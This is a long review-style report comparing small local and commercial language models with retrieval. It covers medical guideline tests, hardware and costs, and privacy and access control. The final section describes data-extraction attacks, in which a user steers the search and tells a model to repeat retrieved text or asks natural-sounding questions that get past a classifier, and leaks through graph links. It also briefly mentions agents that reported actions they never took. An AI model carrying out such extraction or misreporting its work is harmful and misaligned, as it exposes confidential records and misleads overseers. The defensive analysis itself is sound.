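Samples stay this small partly because experts have to read everything. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) describes a device for breast cancer meetings that stores 177 pages from the English guideline body NICE as plain text. A program cuts the guidelines into single recommendations, labels each with its section, number and page, and retrieves five per patient. The test compares each model's recommendations with and without the guideline text, which shows what the model can do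 from its training alone. It does not include a comparison with a larger model.

Clinicians had to review 24 written recommendations, one for each combination of six patient cases, two models and two prompt styles. The alternative was to have the models choose from a fixed list of treatments, so that a program could score their choices against six prepared answers. But the list made the prompt much longer, leaving less room for the patient's case. This is a real drawback for a small model on a small device.

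### The same guideline for every model

The contrast and breast cancer results don't show how the commercial model performs when it gets the documents too. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*. They cut two German guidelines, on narrowed neck arteries and on acute stroke, into 770 plain-text passages and wrote 85 questions that a clinician might ask. Four models answered each question with the same five passages, and GPT-4o mini also answered without any. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist marked the answers without knowing which model had written them.

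| Model | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no passages | 20.0% | 47.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.6% | 27.1% | 15.3% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56.6% | 25.9% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.7% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 18.8% | 10.6% |

Giving GPT-4o mini passages almost tripled its share of correct answers. The differences among the four models with passages were not statistically significant, although a test of 85 questions could easily miss a real difference. Claude answered 11 more questions correctly than GPT-4o mini.

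All four models used the same retrieval, as a buyer would want, but they ran on hosted services. None is small enough for a workstation, except possibly GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. The result is still relevant to the contrast study, where the radiologist ranked GPT-4o mini without documents just above Llama with retrieval. If documents help GPT-4o mini about as much on contrast questions as on stroke questions, a hospital that is allowed to send its questions to OpenAI should expect a wider gap between the two models than the published one.

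One of the researchers then reviewed the 50 wrong answers that the four models gave when they had passages. In 40 of them, the search had failed to supply the right text. For example, it returned passages about stents for a question about surgery on the same artery, or a table that the program had turned into unreadable text. In 8 others, the models misread good passages, including one about an age limit for surgery to relieve brain swelling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none of these misreading errors.

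Zarrinkia and colleagues found the reverse with an 8B model. Their questions require combining several facts, whereas one recommendation is often enough to answer a guideline question, and their check on the search was lenient. Still, some of the difference is probably due to the models, and a small model given Vach and colleagues' passages would likely misread more of them than Claude did.

Running the search locally need not make it less accurate. Vach and colleagues tested five search methods on 384 further questions, and BM25 had the right passage among its top five results for 82.0% of them. The open embedding model bge-m3 reached 78.4%, and OpenAI's larger embedding model, the one used in the main test, reached 74.7%. Another open embedding model reached only 34.1%, so the choice needs testing in the site's own language. BM25's lead may be partly due to the questions, because Llama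 3.1 405B wrote each one from the passage the search had to find and probably reused some of its words.

The clinical evidence lacks an experiment that gives a small local model and a strong current commercial model the same guideline and has blinded doctors mark both. Outside medicine, the Los Alamos test on laser fusion came close to this. GPT-5.4 stayed about 15 points ahead of Gemma 4 when both had retrieval.

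### When documents make medical answers worse

Retrieval doesn't always help. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published between 2024 and 2026, which most often tested models with 7B to 14B parameters. The largest gains came from short, authoritative knowledge stores that matched the questions.

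In one of those studies, retrieval from a single cardiology guideline raised ChatGPT-4o's score from 71.1% to 92.1% and DeepSeek R1's from 78.9% to 94.7%. These percentages fit a test of 38 questions, in which case the two models finished one question apart. In another study, a system with 239 pages of guidelines on prostate cancer testing agreed with the guidelines in 95.5% of cases. Junior doctors scored 62.3% from memory and 74.1% when they could consult documents, so access to documents doesn't fully explain the system's advantage.

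The study with the broadest store in the review, 30 million abstracts of medical papers, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,000 cases from hospital records. The model did better without retrieval than with it. In a German emergency department, searching by meaning introduced formal errors into 23% of responses, and doctors found the answers of a Mixtral model without retrieval the most useful.

Small models seem to need better-prepared documents. In a study of sleep medicine, retrieval lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B by 7.1%. The researchers then split the source text by its table of contents, so that each passage covered one topic, and searched it with BM25 and a dense retriever trained on biomedical text. This turned the loss into a mean gain of 6.1%. The method uses the documents' existing structure and needs no graph or larger model, so it is an inexpensive first step for a clinic or any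 other site with well-organised manuals.

Patel and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason need less help from retrieval, because R1 and OpenAI's reasoning models gained little or nothing from it in a study of radiation oncology. But R1 gained 16 points from the cardiology guideline. What the model already knew about each subject may explain the difference better than its ability to reason. Even a strong reasoning model would have to look up a hospital's own protocols, which no model has seen.

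The review also concludes, citing three studies, that small local models can approach or exceed larger commercial ones after careful adaptation. According to the review, the contrast study preserved the privacy advantages of local deployment, but that study's main test ran on two outside services.

### Questions about scientific papers

Scientific literature gives a cleaner test of the effect of model size when both models see the same text. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* compares 3B and 8B Llama models. Both answered 108 questions that each draw on several papers, using passages from a plain-text store of 165,000 papers, mainly in computer science and physics. They also answered yes, no or maybe to biomedical questions from PubMedQA under three conditions.

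| Test | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-paper questions, quality without passages (1–5) | 4.19 | 4.32 |
| Multi-paper questions, quality with passages (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.04 |
| Citation score (F1) without passages | 0% | 0% |
| Citation score (F1) with passages | 17.7% | 24.9% |
| PubMedQA accuracy without passages | 64.4% | 64.8% |
| PubMedQA accuracy with the right abstract | 62.4% | 75.6% |
| PubMedQA accuracy with passages from the store | 49.1% | 45.9% |

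The quality scores come from language models that judged how well organised, relevant and complete each answer was, not whether it was true. Both Llama models scored higher without retrieval, when they could not cite any source correctly. A scientist who needs to check a claim would prefer the lower-scoring answers with retrieval. Model judges rated retrieval more generously than the radiologist did in the contrast study, but less generously than a careful reader would here. Because they do not consistently overrate or underrate retrieval, a buyer cannot simply adjust the scores to correct for their errors.

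The PubMedQA rows separate what a model knows from how well it uses a text. Without passages, the two models scored the same. With the right abstract, the 8B model's score rose by 11 points, while the 3B model's fell slightly. The larger model's advantage was its ability to use the text, which is U in the accounting formula.

The last row shows results with a store from the wrong field, whose passages came mostly from physics and computer science. Both models did far worse with these passages than with none. Fine-tuning on scholarly questions raised the 3B model's score with them to 58.0%, still below the 60.6% it scored without passages. A site whose users ask about subjects outside its documents would do better if the program withheld weak search results.

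On the multi-paper questions, a fine-tuned 3B model scored 4.00 for quality, almost the same as the 8B model without fine-tuning, which scored 4.04. The paper's conclusion that small models can approach larger systems is based on comparisons like this one. The largest model in its tables has 8B parameters, so the study does not compare small models with the commercial models that many scholarly assistants use.

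### Structured stores

Most of these specialist tests used plain text. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* includes a structured part, in which a program answers questions such as an author's citation count by filling in one of 18 fixed SPARQL queries. The paper does not evaluate that part because it lacked a standard set of questions.

In *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*, Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) describe a Dana-Farber Cancer Institute tool that connects a large language model to a database, curated by specialists, that links genetic changes in tumours to approved drugs. Approvals change often, so a model relying only on its training can be out of date. According to Chau (2026), in *Dana‑Farber Researchers Develop AI Assistant to Help Oncologists Navigate Precision Cancer Treatments*, the tool was right on up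 to 95% of invented queries and 93% of real ones from practising oncologists. The small drop from invented to real queries is encouraging, and few of the other studies report one. The work did not test a small model, though a lookup like this leaves the model relatively little to do.

In *EchoRAG*, Beckhauser and Fileto (2025) gave 8B models facts from a graph, along with worked examples of the kind they tend to get wrong. They report that across eight datasets covering classification, information extraction, sentiment analysis and fake news detection, the aided small models came close to or surpassed large models. The comparison appears to be between small models with both aids and large models without them. The results are also weak evidence about specialist knowledge, because tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive depend mostly on text already in the prompt. Models trained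 to reason at length did poorly on these tasks and took up to 97% longer than the compact models.

The closest test for finance is Tuan and Sanyal's set of business tasks, but they did not try any small models on it. None of these studies covers legal work, so a law firm would have to extrapolate from the hospital and laboratory results.

### Harm and use with real patients

An average score can hide harmful answers. Lanter, Masel and colleagues (2026) measured harm separately in *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*. They wrote 20 questions that patients might ask after orthopaedic surgery and put them to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two open-weight models running inside the hospital, OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120B parameters) and the Swiss model Apertus (70B). The study did not test small models or retrieval. Two senior surgeons and two residents rated every answer without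 knowing its source.

On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude scored 0.949, GPT-5 0.937, GPT-OSS 0.873 and Apertus 0.693. The reviewers flagged harm in 22.5% of their ratings of Apertus, and invented content in the same share. They flagged harm in at most 3.8% of ratings for the other three models, including GPT-OSS. A hospital can therefore run a model locally without a high rate of harmful answers, but choosing a model with 70B parameters does not guarantee this.

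The four surgeons gave Apertus 18 harmful ratings, spread over 9 of its 20 answers. On average, two of the four flagged each of these answers, so they often disagreed about what was dangerous. Their overall agreement was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A study with a single doctor as judge, like the contrast study's main test, would not reveal such disagreement. Lanter and colleagues suggest that a smaller model trained only on orthopaedic literature and hospital protocols could outperform a general commercial one, but this has not been tested.

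Invented cases also tend to be tidier than real ones. They include the facts that the question needs, while a referral may leave out the patient's kidney function or give it wrongly. Accuracy can also fall when a system moves to another hospital. Patel and colleagues describe a 6B model, tuned on emergency notes, that correctly distinguished strokes from other conditions in 99.0% of cases at the hospital that developed it. With patients from two other groups, it was right in 95.5% and 79.1% of cases. Any site would need to test a finished system on its own records before adopting it.

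Of the 35 studies in the review, 22 were benchmarks run entirely on a computer and 4 followed new patients or cases as they arrived. Patel and colleagues judged 25 to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk, mostly because the researchers had not tested on outside data or checked whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. An earlier review they cite counted 4,609 studies of language models across clinical medicine, of which 1,048 used real patient data and 19 were randomised trials.

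Trials can give different results from benchmarks because doctors decide how to use the model's answers. In one randomised trial, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases, some with a commercial language model and some with only their usual resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning. A local system could match a commercial model's answers without changing care, depending on when doctors consult it and whether they notice its mistakes.

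## Hardware, speed and cost of running the system on site

Several of the "local" models in the medical tests ran on hosted services, so those tests show little about what a hospital would need in its own server room. A machine's memory limits which models it can run, and the length of the prompt strongly affects how soon they answer. Whether the machine saves money depends mostly on how many questions people ask and which commercial model it replaces.

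### Memory for the model and the prompt

To run fast, a model's parameters have to fit in the memory of a graphics card. The memory they take, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 750B | 1,500 GB | 750 GB | 375 GB |

Current consumer graphics cards have 16 or 32 GB of memory. At 4 bits per weight, an 8B model fits on either, a 70B model needs two of the larger cards, and a 750B model needs a server. Small open-weight models current in late 2026 include Alibaba's Qwen3.5, whose sizes include 2B, 4B and 9B. Nitor Infotech, a software company, also lists Google's Gemma 4 and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Most published speed tests still use earlier versions of these models.

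The prompt takes memory too. As a model reads, it stores two lists of numbers (a key and a value) for every token at each of its layers, and it consults them for each word it writes. Asad, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Is Not Free*, give the size of this cache. Apart from a small overhead when it is compressed, it is

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bits ÷ 8

Llama-3.1-8B keeps keys and values in memory for each token it processes. It has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so at 16 bits per number a token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A prompt of 10,000 tokens, the length that Zarrinkia and colleagues retrieved for each question, takes 1.3 GB.

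For one user, the cache adds about 1.3 GB to the 4 GB of parameters. If eight people ask at once, the caches take 10.5 GB, and a 16 GB card is nearly full before the search models load. Cutting the text to 4,000 tokens, as the graph walk does, would reduce the eight caches to 4.2 GB.

Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, ran into this limit with Gemma 3 12B. Its parameters take only 6 GB at 4 bits, but it ran out of memory on a 16 GB card when the prompts had 8,000 tokens. They also measured how long Qwen3-8B, at 4 bits, took to start answering. These are the delays in seconds, usually with eight requests at once for the shorter prompts and four for the longer ones.

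| Graphics card | List price | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | $500 | 9.7 | 12.4 | – |
| Two RTX 5060 Ti | $1,000 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| RTX 5070 Ti, 16 GB | $900 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 46.1 |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | $2,000 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

With prompts of only 256 tokens, the cheapest card began answering 64 simultaneous requests in 0.35 seconds. A site with a cheap card can therefore gain as much by retrieving less text as by buying a better card.

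### What quantization costs in accuracy

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit number can take 16. To quantize a model, a program splits the parameters into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If the values in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the 16 levels are 0.1 apart, and the program stores 0.33 as 0.3. One unusually large value stretches the scale and makes the steps coarser for the whole group. Christou and Tsoumakas cite 2025 work suggesting that small models degrade more at 4 bits than large ones, because much of the small models' information is in a few such large values.

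Compressing a model to 4 bits causes only a small average loss in quality on retrieved text. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits stayed within 1% to 2% of the uncompressed model. *Edge-Native Multimodal RAG* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.164 at 16 bits and 0.157 at 4 bits. Faithfulness, the share of an answer that the supplied text supports, fell from 0.618 to 0.583. A different 4-bit method reached an F1 of 0.168 and a faithfulness of 0.604, so the choice of method mattered about as much as the number of bits.

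*Compress and Forget* (2026) also found a gap of only 1 to 2 points overall between 4 and 16 bits, but the gap grew to 10 to 13 points when the prompt contained several similar values for the same item, some of them outdated. In those cases, the compressed models more often gave an old value. A factory whose document store holds both the old and the new edition of a manual is in that situation. Removing withdrawn documents from the store is probably a better remedy than buying a graphics card with more memory.

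The prompt's cache is more sensitive to reduced precision than the model's parameters. A program can compute the cache for a fixed text once and reload it for each question, which would suit the plant ontology that Joo and Kim put into every prompt. Asad and colleagues stored such caches for Qwen2.5-7B at different precisions. Accuracy hardly changed at 8 bits, but at 4 bits, on one of their two question sets, 133 of 900 answers went from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right.

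Among the answers whose correctness did not change, a model judge found 231 less well supported by the documents and 24 better supported. When the prompt held five passages, the 4-bit cache also produced empty or endlessly repeating answers in up to 6% of cases. The 4-bit cache was 3.6 times smaller than the original and the 8-bit cache 1.9 times smaller, but given these problems, 8 bits looks like the sensible limit for compression.

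Compressing the search model saves little memory. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) used an embedding model of 0.6B parameters, which takes 1.2 GB at 16 bits and 0.3 GB at 4. When the queries were encoded at 4 bits, a Qwen3-8B reader scored between 41.2% and 42.7% on Natural Questions, depending on the method, compared with 42.7% before compression, but between 24% and 32% of its answers changed. A site that had checked its most important questions by hand would have to check them again after compressing the model.

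### Answers without a graphics card

In *Little Brains, Big Feats*, Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an office computer without a graphics card could answer questions from documents. Their company, Siberian Neuronets, ran 17 models of 1B to 8B parameters, nearly all compressed to 4 or 5 bits per weight, on ordinary processors within 16 GB of memory. The models answered 500 questions in Russian from Wikipedia-based tests and a private collection of conference talks. Each question came with its documents, so the test did not cover search. Three language models graded the answers from 0 to 1, and the team timed the answers to 50 of the questions.

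| Model | Correctness | Faithfulness | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 115 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 | 0.72 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.77 | 67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.58 | 0.74 | 55 |
| Qwen3-4B, July 2025 version | 0.71 | 0.80 | 71 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 0.69 | 0.81 | 205 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.83 | 339 |
| GPT-5-mini, same documents | 0.73 | 0.89 | – |
| GPT-5-mini, no documents | 0.47 | – | – |

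Baturova and colleagues gave the documents to both the small models and the commercial one, GPT-5-mini. The newer 4B model came within 0.02 of GPT-5-mini on correctness but trailed it by more on faithfulness. They conclude that some small models surpassed larger ones, but none of their small models beat GPT-5-mini on either measure. The scores should also be read with some caution, since GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B were two of the three judges.

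The original Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B probably took so long because they write out reasoning before answering, which had almost no benefit on this test. The company chose the newer 4B model for its own product. A 71-second wait for an answer may be acceptable to someone drafting a report, but it is probably too slow for a nurse at a bedside.

### A complete assistant on one card

Unlike *Little Brains, Big Feats*, *RAGnaroX* (Dornauer and Racasan, 2026) includes search. Its assistant runs entirely on a desktop computer with 64 GB of RAM and one RTX 4090 graphics card with 24 GB of memory. It searches with BM25 and embeddings, reranks the results with a small model, and passes the top three passages to Qwen3-4B, quantized to 8 bits. It can also call other software, for example to open a support ticket.

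On single-fact questions, the search scored 0.90 for precision (how well it ranks relevant passages above irrelevant ones) and 0.94 for recall (how much of the needed information it finds). On multi-hop questions, the scores fell to 0.42 and 0.52. Answers took under 2.5 seconds for single facts and under 3.8 seconds for multi-hop questions with models below 5 billion parameters. This speed depends on short prompts. Three passages of 350 tokens come to about 1,050 tokens, a tenth of what the KET-RAG index supplied.

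Dornauer and Racasan also compared 4B and 14B versions of Qwen3 on English, German and Spanish material. They write that the 14B model clearly outperformed the 4B one, but the two models' scores are closer than that suggests.

| Documents / questions | Search precision | Faithfulness, 14B / 4B | Relevance, 14B / 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English / English | 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| German / German | 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.41 / 0.44 |
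| Spanish / Spanish | 0.82 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| German / English | 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| German / Spanish | 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.47 |

Across the nine language pairs, the 14B model scored higher on faithfulness in eight, by 0.03 on average. Scores changed by about as much when Dornauer and Racasan switched the judging model. The faithfulness gap was large only for German documents with Spanish questions. On relevance (how directly the answer addresses the question), each model scored higher in four pairs and they tied in one. When the documents and questions were in different languages, the search results worsened far more than the models' answers did, so an office with mixed-language files should improve its search before it buys a bigger model.

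Another test compared RAGnaroX with a hotel-software company's commercial system on 250 questions about the company's documentation. The commercial system found more of the needed information (recall of 0.90 against 0.83). RAGnaroX scored 12% lower on faithfulness when the commercial system used GPT-4.1 to write its answers, but the two systems were comparable when it used GPT-4.1-mini. Both GPT models date from 2025.

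### What a question costs

*Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists OpenAI's price for a million input tokens as $0.10 with GPT-6 Luna, the company's cheapest current model, and $10 with GPT-6 Astra. Output tokens cost five times as much. *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the mid-range GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At these prices, a question with 10,000 tokens of retrieved text and a 500-token answer costs about $0.00125 with Luna, $0.025 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $0.125 with Astra. Outside companies also host open-weight models, and *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) gives their prices as of May.

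Suppose a firm builds a $4,000 workstation around an RTX 5090 and keeps it for three years, which comes to $111 a month. Electricity adds about $40 a month at the US rate of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, even if the card runs at full load all the time. If someone also spends one day a month on updates and faults, at $60 an hour, the total is about $630 a month, and three quarters of that is staff time.

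At the other extreme, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the cost of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre cards at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $16,900 a month for a machine that could run a very large open-weight model. The last two columns show how many questions a month each machine must answer to cost less than the service.

| Service | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of 1,000 questions | Workstation pays above | Server pays above |
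|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.25 | 504,000 | 13.5 million |
| GPT-OSS, hosted | $0.15 / $0.60 | $1.80 | 350,000 | 9.4 million |
| Qwen 3.5, hosted | $0.60 / $3.60 | $7.80 | 81,000 | 2.2 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $25 | 25,000 | 675,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $125 | 5,000 | 135,000 |

The workstation becomes cheaper than Sol at about 1,250 questions per working day, or about a dozen from each of 100 employees. It is hardly ever cheaper than Luna. Knoop and Holtmann measured 411 output tokens a second on this card with 8,000-token prompts. At that speed, it can produce about 470,000 answers in a month of office hours, which is below the break-even volume for Luna. The rows also compare models of different quality. An 8B model can replace Astra only on questions it answers well enough, and the earlier tests suggest this excludes many multi-hop questions.

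Prompt caching lowers the cost of using the API. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens for input to Sol that repeats an earlier request. If every prompt began with the same 10,000 tokens, such as a plant ontology, 1,000 questions would cost about $6, and the workstation would have to answer 105,000 questions a month to break even.

Maintaining the index is a separate cost of $480 a month if it takes a second day of staff time, more than three times the monthly cost of the machine and its electricity. The firm needs that work whichever model it uses, so this cost mostly doesn't affect the choice. But if the small model needs a graph to do well and the commercial one works well enough with plain passages, the extra work on the graph is a cost of using the small model.

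### Why published break-even points disagree

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) finds that a 32B model on a single $2,000 card pays for itself in 2.3 months compared with using GPT-5, while a trillion-parameter model on $240,000 of cards takes 69 months. The calculation leaves out staff costs and assumes the machine runs at full capacity throughout the working day. At a tenth of that capacity, the smaller machine would take about two years to pay for itself.

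They also assume two output tokens for every input token. A system with retrieval uses more input than output, with 20 input tokens per output token in the example above. At GPT-5's prices, the assumed mix costs $7.08 per million tokens and the retrieval mix costs $1.67. A local card also processes input much faster than it generates output, which offsets some of the difference.

Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, reach the opposite result with 7B to 8B models on a rented data-centre card. The card costs $2,241 a month. To break even with a service charging $0.60 per million tokens, it would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month, but they put its capacity at 288 million.

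That capacity looks much too low. It amounts to about 157 tokens a second at full speed, but in their own measurements 200 simultaneous users each received more than 20 tokens a second, or over 4,000 in total. At 70% use, the card could then produce more than 7 billion tokens a month and would be cheaper than the $0.60 service, though not cheaper than one charging $0.15. That output would require about 200 simultaneous users at nearly all hours, which few organisations have.

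How busy the hardware is therefore matters more than its price, as *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) also argues. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares costs for one developer's work. The commercial service cost only $0.57 per million tokens, mostly because of caching. A rented on-site equivalent cost $2.83 if shared with others and $11.87 if reserved for the developer alone. The total commercial bill was still more than three times that of the shared machine, because the commercial model processed 17 times as many tokens.

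### The economic case for small models

The best-known case for small models is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by Belcak and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, often by calling other software. Belcak and colleagues argue that most of these steps are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form or turning a request into a command, and that small models already do them well.

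"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that serving a 7B model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70B to 175B. It therefore argues that an agent should use small models by default and call a large one only for the steps that need it. It also suggests that companies log an agent's calls, group the recurring ones and fine-tune a small model for each group.

The earlier tests on naming relations and searching Freebase support this division between small and large models. Small models did well at single narrow choices once they were trained or built for them, but planning a search took a larger model.

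The main objection is that the cost of serving a model at full load differs from what a buyer pays, because providers spread their hardware over many customers while a firm's own card sits idle at night. Belcak and colleagues discussed this objection and left it partly open, and price cuts have since strengthened it. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI cut prices by half or more in September, which makes its cheapest tier an affordable option for routine extraction and summaries. At $1.25 per 1,000 questions, a firm that is allowed to use Luna has little financial reason to run an 8B model.

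A firm that isn't allowed to send its documents off site can ignore hosted prices, but it must still consider larger open-weight models. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Knoop and Holtmann found that on one RTX 5090 it began to answer four 8,000-token prompts in 0.5 seconds and produced about 320 tokens a second. Gemma 3 27B also fitted on that card, but took about 6 seconds to begin. A site that buys this card for an 8B model could often run a model two or three times the size at no extra hardware cost, unless many people use it at once.

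## What local deployment protects and what it does not

Running a model on site keeps an organisation's documents from outside companies only if every other part of the system also runs there. Even then, staff may be able to retrieve records they have no right to read, and a tampered document does as much harm as it would in a hosted system.

### One patient question in two systems

Suppose a radiographer types, "Can Anna Keller have iodine contrast tomorrow? Her eGFR is 28." (eGFR estimates kidney function, and 28 is low.) The local assistant that Dornauer and Racasan built uses separate models to embed a question like this, rerank the search results, call other software and write the answer. An organisation could run each model itself or rent it.

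| Step | What the step handles | Who could see it, all on site | Who could see it, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing, before any question | Every document | The hospital's administrators | Embedding provider |
| Embedding the question | Name and eGFR | The same | Embedding provider |
| Searching the index | The question's embedding, stored passages | The same | Database host |
| Reranking | The question and every candidate passage | The same | Reranking provider |
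| Writing the answer | The question and the chosen passages | The same | Model provider |
| Logging | Any of the above | Anyone who can open the logs | Each provider, for as long as it keeps them |

A hosted embedding service receives more of a hospital's data than a hosted language model does. If a hospital stores 100,000 passages and its staff ask 1,000 questions a month, with five passages in each prompt, a hosted language model receives at most 5,000 passages a month. A hosted embedding service receives all 100,000 when the hospital builds the index, and every question after that. A hosted reranker that sorts 50 candidates per question receives up to 50,000 passages a month. A hospital that runs the language model itself but rents the embedding, as in the main test of the contrast study, therefore still sends every passage to an outside service. Building a graph with an outside model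 also exposes the whole store, which small relation extractors like those of Christou and Tsoumakas could help to avoid.

Software on the hospital's own machines can also send data out. Some open-source databases and agent frameworks report usage statistics to their developers unless the operator switches this off, and debugging tools may send complete prompts to a hosted dashboard. Blocking the server's outgoing connections is safer than checking each program's settings.

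### Staff who can retrieve what they may not read

*SoK*, a 2026 review of privacy in retrieval systems, recommends local deployment to guard against outside exposure, but it also lists insiders with access to the retrieval pipeline as a major risk. Moving the system on site does not reduce that risk. For example, a hospital's record system may stop a receptionist from opening psychiatric notes, but if the search index covers those notes and returns them without checking the user's access rights, the receptionist can get them by asking a question.

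*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found that when an assistant's store had no access checks, 82% of 100,000 prompts contained at least one item the user had no right to see. Those prompts contained 2.7 such items on average. When the program checked rights before ranking the results, no forbidden item got through. The check also raised the share of permitted evidence that the search found by about 30 percentage points, probably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

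*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways to enforce such rights:

- The program labels each passage with access attributes and filters by them during the search. Most databases support this, but a change of policy means relabelling every affected passage.
- Each group of users has its own collection, which gives the strongest isolation but duplicates any document that several groups need.
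- The program searches everything and removes forbidden passages before the model sees them. This is the easiest to build, but a single faulty filter exposes the data.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, cites a test in which filtering after the search still exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, the same approach let no forbidden text reach the model. The two results probably differ in what they count as exposure, because even a perfect filter handles forbidden passages before dropping them. Enforcing access rules inside the database avoids this. In another test cited in the survey, it cut leakage between groups of users from 0.2% of 1,000 queries to zero.

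A language model is a poor choice for deciding who may read what. The survey describes an AI filter that inferred permissions from a user's role and scored an F1 of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

Knowledge graphs can leak confidential documents through links, which plain passage search does not use. In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) built a store of 1,000 invented documents belonging to four organisations. The search checked access rights when it fetched the first passages, but not when it followed links from them. An engineer could ask an ordinary question about a login service, get a permitted document, and reach another organisation's confidential incident report because both documents mention the same supplier.

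Of 500 such questions, 95% brought in at least one forbidden item, without anyone having planted anything. Thornton's published ratios imply an average of 16 to 19 forbidden items per question. The share of questions that leaked was 70% on e-mails from the energy company Enron and 9% on company filings, which have few entities in common. Plain search leaked nothing on any of the three datasets. Checking access rights again at every hop removed all of the leakage with almost no loss of speed, even when 5% of the access labels were wrong. The survey reports weaknesses when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong, so the quality of the labels matters as much as the check.

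A system that queries a database directly needs finer access rules. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends checking, before the query runs and outside the language model, whether the user may see the entity, the data source and the individual fields. The check also has to come before the system asks a clarifying question, because a question like "Did you mean the Anna Keller in the psychiatric ward?" already reveals confidential information.

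An audit log lets the hospital find out afterwards who retrieved what. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing such systems, would record the query, the user's identity, the access decision and the reason for it, and the identity and version of each source. The software that carries out each step should record it directly rather than rely on the model's account, since the plant agents described earlier reported actions they had never taken. The log also needs its own access rules, because a file of complete prompts collects sensitive passages about many patients in one place, and the people who maintain servers can often read it.

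### Copying the store by asking questions

A user with an ordinary account can try to copy the retrieval store through the chat window. The usual attack combines text that steers the search with an instruction telling the model to repeat whatever the search finds. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks against four defences on stores that included medical conversations and company e-mails. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B repeated less of the retrieved text than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, apparently because the larger models follow instructions better.

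That advantage disappeared when the attacker asked natural-sounding questions instead of ordering the model to repeat its prompt. Such questions also got past a classifier meant to reject suspicious requests. Requiring high similarity between the question and the passage stopped nearly all the attacks but also removed many passages that honest users needed.

Structured stores leaked more information per token, because a triple contains a fact and little else. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compared plain passages with two graph systems, each built from 5,000 documents. The table gives the average share of retrieved entities and relations that appeared in answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo to 250 general attack questions.

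| Store | Medical conversations: entities / relations | E-mails: entities / relations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain passages | 9.1% / 0.7% | 9.3% / 2.6% |
| LightRAG | 30.8% / 21.2% | 45.3% / 35.1% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 72.8% / 68.3% | 68.3% / 67.4% |

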